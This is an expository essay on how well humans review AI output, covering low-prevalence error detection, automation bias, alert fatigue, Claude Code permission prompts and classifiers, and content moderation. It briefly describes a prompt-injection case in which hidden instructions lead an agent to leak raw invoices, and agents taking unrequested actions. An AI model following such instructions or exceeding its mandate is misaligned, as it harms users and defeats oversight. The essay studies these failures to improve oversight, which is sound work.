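In the closest human test, a 2025 study described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and they missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

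A miss rate of around 70% among qualified reviewers is alarming, and it would more than triple the number of harmful outputs that a clean sample can't rule out. But the overall rate doesn't show how many faults were missed because they were rare. Some of the physicians may have been hurried, and some may have trusted the draft because a machine wrote it (automation bias).

Software reviewers also miss faults, especially omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models checking clinical notes also had trouble detecting omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested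 restored detection to a usable level. A clinic that used software to check translations would therefore still want someone to look for missing instructions, even though people miss many of those too.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives people AI-written text and varies how rare the errors are, though one would not be hard to run. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has a suitable design, in which a reviewer checks short financial briefs that contain either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer can look up the original figures one line at a time, and the software counts the lookups to measure effort as well as accuracy. That reviewer was an AI model, and the paper cautions that the test is not direct evidence about people. With human reviewers and error rates of 50%, 10% and 1%, the same design could show whether people check less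 as errors become rarer.

### Planted errors and bursts of practice

Becker and colleagues list several of the many plausible remedies that have disappointed researchers. Using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't make their searches more thorough. Dividing the display into two halves didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect, and neither did recording people on video, although the recording improved detection overall. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the effect, so disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds may not be enough to make reviewers careful.

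As part of a series of seven experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted the ordinary search with a burst of trials in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of the seven changes that improved detection of rare targets, and that it also produced more false alarms. The theory would predict both results if the burst led people to expect more targets and lower their criterion for reporting one.

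Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with planted targets scattered through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Some students also had a burst of 50 extra trials halfway through, half of which contained a T. Others had 50 extra trials scattered at random, all containing a T. Students received feedback only on the extra trials. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary trials by about the same amount, without significantly increasing false alarms.

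In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each letter. The more often they planted a letter, the better people became at finding it, but when they planted only one of the two, people didn't improve at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted letters drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them search more of the display. A final experiment suggested that planting targets helps by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

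Airports already plant targets using a system called threat image projection, which many countries require. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the officer spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Officers whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training. Airports use the system mainly to train staff and measure their performance, but Becker and colleagues suggest that it may also directly improve detection of real threats. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

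Planted errors are clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers miss errors in AI text. If the clinic slips 100 mistranslated letters into the nurse's queue over a few months and the nurse misses 30, the miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 22% and 40%. The clinic could then work out how much confidence to place in a sample where the nurse finds no errors. Software would have to withdraw every planted letter after the nurse's decision, because otherwise the letters the nurse missed would go to patients.

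No one has tested whether planted errors would also make the nurse better at finding real ones, and Becker and colleagues' second experiment gives reason to doubt it. Errors in text vary far more than guns do in appearance. Planting letters with altered numbers might train the nurse to check numbers without making a dropped "not" any easier to catch. The clinic would have to plant every kind of error it could think of, and might still miss the most dangerous kind.

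Planting faulty letters also takes up the nurse's time. If one letter in 1,000 has a real error, the clinic would need to add about 110 faulty letters to each 1,000 to raise the apparent error rate to 10%. The nurse would then spend a tenth of the working day on letters that no patient needs. Planting a burst of 20 letters at the start of each shift might take less time, but nobody knows how long the effect would last in a job like this.

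### Shorter shifts and second readers

Mackworth's result suggests that reviewers should work for half an hour at a time. This is one of the easier remedies to apply to text, and it needn't double the number of staff if reviewers alternate reading with other duties. However, shorter shifts probably wouldn't do much about the problem of faults being rare. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each output reads 60 in half an hour. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, that reviewer will meet a fault about once in 17 shifts, so even a well-rested reviewer will have little reason to expect one in the next shift.

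A second reader could catch more faults. If two people each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 9%. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, give some support for assuming independence. They describe earlier findings that when people miss a T among Ls, the misses are largely random, so missing a target once tends not to change the chance of missing it on a second look. Even the same reader might catch some errors by checking again.

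But studies of pairs have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Both readers can expect to find nothing wrong, and each may relax because the other is checking. If two of Biro's physicians had independently reviewed each message, each with a 70% miss rate, together they would still have missed about half of the errors while doing twice the reviewing work.

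The benefit of a second reader should carry over to text better if the readers know different things. A pharmacist and a translator would probably miss different things in the clinic's letter. Litvak's results suggest that the same is true of AI systems, which together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter because if any one of several reviewers can stop a letter, they will also wrongly stop more letters than a single reviewer would.

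### Changing what mistakes cost the reviewer

Organisations can also change the rewards and penalties that set the reviewer's criterion. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation makes some difference. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. A bonus for each error found could therefore help the nurse, but it is unlikely to cancel out the effect of months of correct letters.

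Making false alarms less burdensome should work just as well in theory, because β depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. Suppose that holding a letter now means filling in a form, telephoning a doctor and explaining the delay to a manager. If the nurse could instead send a doubtful letter to a colleague with one click, and the colleague could settle it in a minute, a false alarm might be a tenth as burdensome. At 1% prevalence and a d′ of 2, the best threshold for a nurse who had weighed the two mistakes equally would then catch 44% of the errors instead of 10%. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who read AI text. The colleague would receive about 160 sound letters for every 44 bad ones, so more than one letter in five would contain a real error, compared with one in a hundred in the nurse's queue.

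## Whether high volume turns approval into rubber-stamping

Most people who approve what AI systems do are busy with something else, unlike a nurse whom the clinic hires to check translations, who can give them her full attention. Until August 2026, for example, Claude Code normally asked its user's permission before running a command or changing a file, which could mean dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day. A user who approves them without judging them is rubber-stamping. The number of prompts is an obvious possible cause, but people may also approve bad actions because the prompt contains too little information, because the machine is usually right, or because mistakes have no consequences for them.

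### Errors of omission and commission

Research on cockpits and control rooms describes two ways people rely too much on machines that usually work. Complacency means checking the machine too little, and automation bias means accepting its suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. A hundred times during the session, something needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

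The aid gave no warning on six events. Students who had it missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors, because people overlook a problem that the machine failed to report. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students made a commission error by following it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students made all six commission errors, and only one student made none.

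On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They knew it made mistakes and could catch them on the same screen, but they were also busy with the joystick. In their 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

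Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. If students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would do more harm than good once it was wrong about more than one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important. The clinic could not do that, because one wrong instruction about a blood thinner outweighs ten better-worded parking reminders.

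Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that even a diligent person may be unable to monitor some machines. When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can presumably click "approve" in the same way. The argument is weaker when the output can wait and checking it is quicker than producing it, as with the clinic's translations.

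### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with prompts that interrupt skilled people. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies or dangerous drug combinations, and a doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert and prescribe anyway. The override rate is therefore the closest thing hospitals have to an approval rate.

Override rates for medication alerts are very high. Doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a 95% override rate for 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two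 medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Researchers often attribute such rates to alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

But the doctors may have been right to override many of these alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their alerts to minimise unimportant ones. Doctors and other prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68% of them appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The 60% override rate alone couldn't have shown how many overrides were sound and how many were dangerous mistakes.

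### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a trial of how people respond to permission prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

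143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

With so many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than about two points. The low stakes matter more, because testers were not protecting their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so it isn't clear that the trial made testers look worse than programmers at work.

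Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is based on different people. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, they would be over-represented among those who reached 50, and part of the fall would reflect who they were rather than the effect of the session. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether everyone blocks about one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven blocks them all. In the second case, an employer could pick good reviewers by testing them.

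Anthropic also had a product to justify. It built the classifier to block destructive commands, and the trial used clearly dangerous ones, so the 89% may not apply to subtler commands. Indiscriminate blocking could also produce a high score. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the trial, but the 0.4% that Anthropic reported in March makes that explanation unlikely. The testers' result is harder to dismiss, because even if real programmers blocked three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

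Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

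### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. The trial supports this, but the 97% by itself does not. Let p be the share of commands that a user ought to reject, m the share of those that the user misses, and f the share of acceptable commands that the user rejects anyway. The approval rate is then

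A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 should be rejected and that users reject 2.9% of the acceptable ones, perhaps because they changed their minds about what they want. They would approve 97.0% of all prompts if they caught every bad command and 97.1% if they missed every one. A perfect reviewer who never rejected an acceptable command would approve 99.9%, which is higher than the approval rate of real users.

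When p is small, the approval rate barely depends on m, the quantity that matters for oversight. Planting a fault avoids this problem because the experimenter already knows it should be blocked. If 86% of people approve a command that is certainly dangerous, the fact that most other commands are harmless doesn't justify their approval, though it may explain how they got into the habit.

### Fewer and larger decisions

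Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they don't approve everything. This may be because people judge better when decisions are few, large and written in ordinary language, but plans also give users more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because it would redesign a page they like. To learn whether users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, someone would have to plant one.

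Reducing the number of decisions doesn't seem to be enough to prevent rubber-stamping. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through, so people saw ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

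Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. Participants finished in about 11 minutes, so these results don't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it.

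Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by importance. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1%. Only 3,427 of the more than 120,000 alerts were mandatory, so a few important alerts can apparently work among many minor ones. But mandatory alerts may have worked partly because they are harder to bypass, rather than because doctors read them more carefully.

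A large decision can also come too early. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user could have approved a sensible plan at the start, and the final request looks fine too.

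Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information came with each request.

| Information with the request | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
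| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from spelling out the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Volume, pace, reliability and accountability

Volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They made just 12 decisions and half of the requests were unsafe, so neither a long session nor the rarity of unsafe requests can explain the result. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 95% of those that came after 50 prompts. Even if volume caused the whole increase, it would not explain the high early rate unless testers had brought a habit of approving prompts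 from earlier work.

High volume probably makes rubber-stamping worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or busier wards. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways volume might do harm: people may have too much to process, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A lighter workload would help with overload, but desensitised staff need fewer repeated alerts, even if the total stays the same.

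The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One clinician reported no alert fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

Pace matters separately from volume, because someone who could read a hundred prompts over a month would not have time to read them all in an hour. Better prompts also take longer to judge. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, replacing a short description with the fullest version added about 17 seconds to the median decision. That would add about 28 minutes over 100 prompts, and a programmer in a hurry may not be willing to take that long. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed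 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task affected how closely people examined an agent's actions.

A more reliable agent produces fewer faults, but it also gives people less reason to look, and they miss a larger share of rare faults than of common ones. Hospital alerts have the opposite problem, since many are false. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook real alerts too. Approving a reliable agent's request and overriding a hospital alert both usually turn out fine. Deliberately making an agent less reliable would be a poor remedy. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it.

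Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer could create the same effect with a policy or a signature box. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing instrument readings that had not been there. Reviewers asked afterwards whether they checked may therefore give sincere but false answers.

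### Users who stop approving each action

Many users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off before auto mode became the default.

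Users who stop approving each action may still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people new to Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, which Baum and Laux would call acting as a gate, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which they would call acting as a switch.

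*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. Someone who does all four may be overseeing an agent well without approving any commands.

The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence of better oversight. Users provided missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of how closely anyone is watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

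Interrupting also works only if the damage hasn't happened yet. Claude classified 0.8% of actions in a sample of API traffic as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 8,000 of every million actions are irreversible, and a prompt beforehand offers protection that interrupting afterwards can't.

The February study also did not measure how many faults users missed, and user activity is a poor substitute for that count. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many. They were not rubber-stamping, so fewer prompts would probably not have helped.

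### Absent review and nominal review

The people in all these studies were supposed to respond to a gauge, an alert or a prompt. Nobody has that role for most AI requests. When the marketplace's software labels a million complaints overnight, the labels don't get even the nominal review of a tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it. Automation research doesn't describe requests that nobody reviews, but it helps predict what an organisation would gain by adding a person to approve each one.

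Anthropic's trial suggests that the gain could be very small where good screening already exists. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers blocked only six of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers would have blocked about 17 of the 116 if they had caught them at the same rate as the other dangerous commands, so they seem to have struggled most with the ones the classifier also missed. The testers didn't know that a classifier would judge the same commands, and people who know this in real use might be even less careful.

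Nominal review can also mislead people who weren't there. If nobody reviews the marketplace's labels, a manager who checks the records will find no approvals. But if employees click through every label, the records will contain a million human approvals a night and look exactly like those of careful work. A manager who relies on them may see no need for other safeguards. Planting known errors among the labels would reveal whether employees were reviewing them carefully.

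Nominal review still catches some errors, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the reviewers could do with the time. At five seconds a label, approving a million labels would take 174 employees an eight-hour shift. If they blocked bad labels at the testers' rate, they would stop 13.6% of them. If the same employees instead spent 30 seconds on each label in a random sample, they would get through about one-sixth of the million. If they recognised four out of five of the errors they read, they would stop about 13% of all the bad labels. The marketplace would also have a good estimate of how often its model was wrong.

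## What content moderation shows about sparse human review

Social media companies faced the same choice as the marketplace years ago, on a much larger scale. They can't pay people to look at every post, so software screens most of them, human moderators see a small share, and reviewers label random samples to estimate how much harmful material gets through. Several companies publish the results, so moderation is a good test of whether sampling and screening can replace reading everything.

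### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video offering fake prescription pills, software scans it and may remove it straight away. If the software's score is inconclusive, the video may go to a moderator. If the scan finds nothing, the video stays up unless a viewer reports it. TikTok lets people who report a video follow the outcome in its app.

Flagged and reported posts wait in a queue, which the company ranks by likely harm. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares this to triage in an emergency room, where the most critical cases go first. A moderator then checks the post against the company's rules and decides whether to remove it. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, the company must give the user a reason for removing a post. The user can appeal to the company, and can also take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body.

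A harmful post that software passes and nobody reports never enters the review queue. Facebook (2021) reported that its software found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It warned that this rate doesn't show what the company is missing. If software finds 97 hateful posts, users report three and another 900 stay up, the rate is still 97%. To estimate the 900, reviewers have to label a random sample of what people see.

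### What TikTok, Meta and the EU publish

TikTok removed about 0.4% of the more than 42.2 billion videos users posted between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Figures from the two previous quarters show that software quickly took over the work.

| TikTok worldwide | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3 million | 184.0 million | 188.3 million |
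| Share that software detected | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Videos restored | 8.4 million | 8.8 million | 6.3 million |
| Restored as a share of removed | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Source | IT-Online | IT-Online | allAfrica |

The share that software detected rose by almost ten percentage points in one quarter, while the share of videos restored did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but a wrongly removed video usually counts as restored only if its owner appealed and TikTok agreed.

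TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. The remaining 6.1 million removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day, or one every 37 minutes. That is implausibly long for a short video, so moderators must spend much of their time on videos they leave up, appeals and other work. The figures therefore don't show how long a moderator spends on each decision.

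People produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta, which owns both platforms, removed less than 1% of these items, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewers relabel a sample of removed items to find out how many removals were mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

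The EU also requires platforms to explain each restriction of a post in a "statement of reasons", which the European Commission publishes in a public database without users' names. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports.

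Platforms' own reports often disagree with the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, including removals, but the database holds only about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions as free of automation and said it made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok labelled 91% as fully automated, which fits its own report better. Even where platforms have a legal duty to disclose, outsiders can't reliably tell how many decisions a person made. They have no comparable figures for AI providers' own reading of conversations.

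Appeals provide another check. Since the DSA took effect, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But the nearly 50 million reversals show that platforms can find many mistakes when the people affected know about a decision and can appeal it.

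### How platforms measure prevalence

Platforms use "prevalence" to mean the share of views, rather than the share of posts, that break the rules:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views.

On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07% to 0.08%, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. Facebook (2019) compares the measure to testing air for pollutants. It samples views because a post does harm by being seen, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

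The measure counts views of harmful posts, whatever caused them. People may see a post before anyone detects it or while it waits for review. A moderator may wrongly leave it up, or nobody may ever flag it. A company that counted only the posts it removed would miss the last two cases.

Measuring prevalence takes surprisingly few people. If a share p of views is harmful and reviewers label n views at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

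1.96 × √(p/n).

To measure a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 1.15 million views, even on a platform with many billions of views. At 30 seconds per view, that would take about 20 people three months. A company can label fewer views by sampling more heavily from those that software rates as suspicious and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Pinterest uses AI to help with the labelling so that it can measure prevalence every day. In its example, ten violating views in a sample of 100,000 give a prevalence of 0.01%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.005% and 0.018%.

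Prevalence counts a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a death threat unless the company measures them separately. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether harmful views are spread thinly across all users or concentrated on a few teenagers. It also leaves out wrongful removals. And the company can lower prevalence by dropping one of its own rules, since views of the newly permitted posts no longer count.

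Some harms are also hard to measure this way. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), however, estimates the prevalence of misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

The result also depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, without any sign that users were seeing more of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled samples. If they had been missing some nudity before, the earlier figures were too low.

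### The move from human to AI moderators

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation. The company planned to rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, whose staff had reviewed posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing about half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

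TikTok is also replacing human moderators with AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) covers dismissed workers fighting the cuts, and *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of people.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still write the rules, train and test the models, decide final appeals over disabled accounts, and inform the police when the law requires it. Most of these jobs involve setting or checking rules for all content, while software handles individual posts unless the stakes are high.

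In Meta's tests, the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In an early test on sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But the average 13% reduction in mistakes is modest. If people get ten in every 100 removals wrong, the software would still get about nine wrong.

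The published figures up to June 2026 show no general decline. Precision held steady or improved, and the prevalence of most kinds of violating content barely changed. Violent and graphic content became more common, which Meta attributes to real-world events. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell by nearly 30% in six months, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

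That last result is the best evidence that AI moderation reduces harm, but Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may overlook the same posts, and measured prevalence could fall while users still see just as much harmful content. Human reviewers should continue to label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer.

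Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that "skeleton teams" were struggling to cope, that AI often removed harmless posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* describes similar complaints inside the company about models blocking or hiding harmless content. The employees are anonymous and may have been seeing the worst cases, while Meta has an interest in reporting good test results. Both accounts could be right, since an average can improve while particular languages get worse, and the published figures end five months before the employees spoke.

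### Successes and errors at scale

People who think sampling and screening are enough can point to achievements in content moderation. Facebook reported in 2021 that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half. Measuring prevalence can also reveal problems. After Meta relaxed its enforcement in January 2025, it removed far fewer posts, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's own figures then showed more violent content and harassment. Meta blamed part of the rise on a spike in March, so the policy may not explain all of it, but a small sample had still revealed a change that no individual moderator could have seen.

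But low error rates still produce millions of errors. Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. That is over half a million a day, although it is fewer than one in 1,000 items people produced. TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in late 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate held for the first half of 2026, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads there.

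Platforms also miss a lot of violating content. Facebook reported that its automated moderation in the EU had an accuracy of 100% but a recall of only 52%, which means it missed 48% of violating content. Both figures can be true because violations are rare. If one item in 10,000 breaks the rules, software that misses half of the violations and raises hardly any false alarms still judges about 99.99% of items correctly. An AI provider that advertised the accuracy of its screening could be hiding an equally high miss rate.

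Instagram reported a recall of 73% and TikTok 94%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects how YouTube calculated the figures, so comparing platforms on these numbers is risky.

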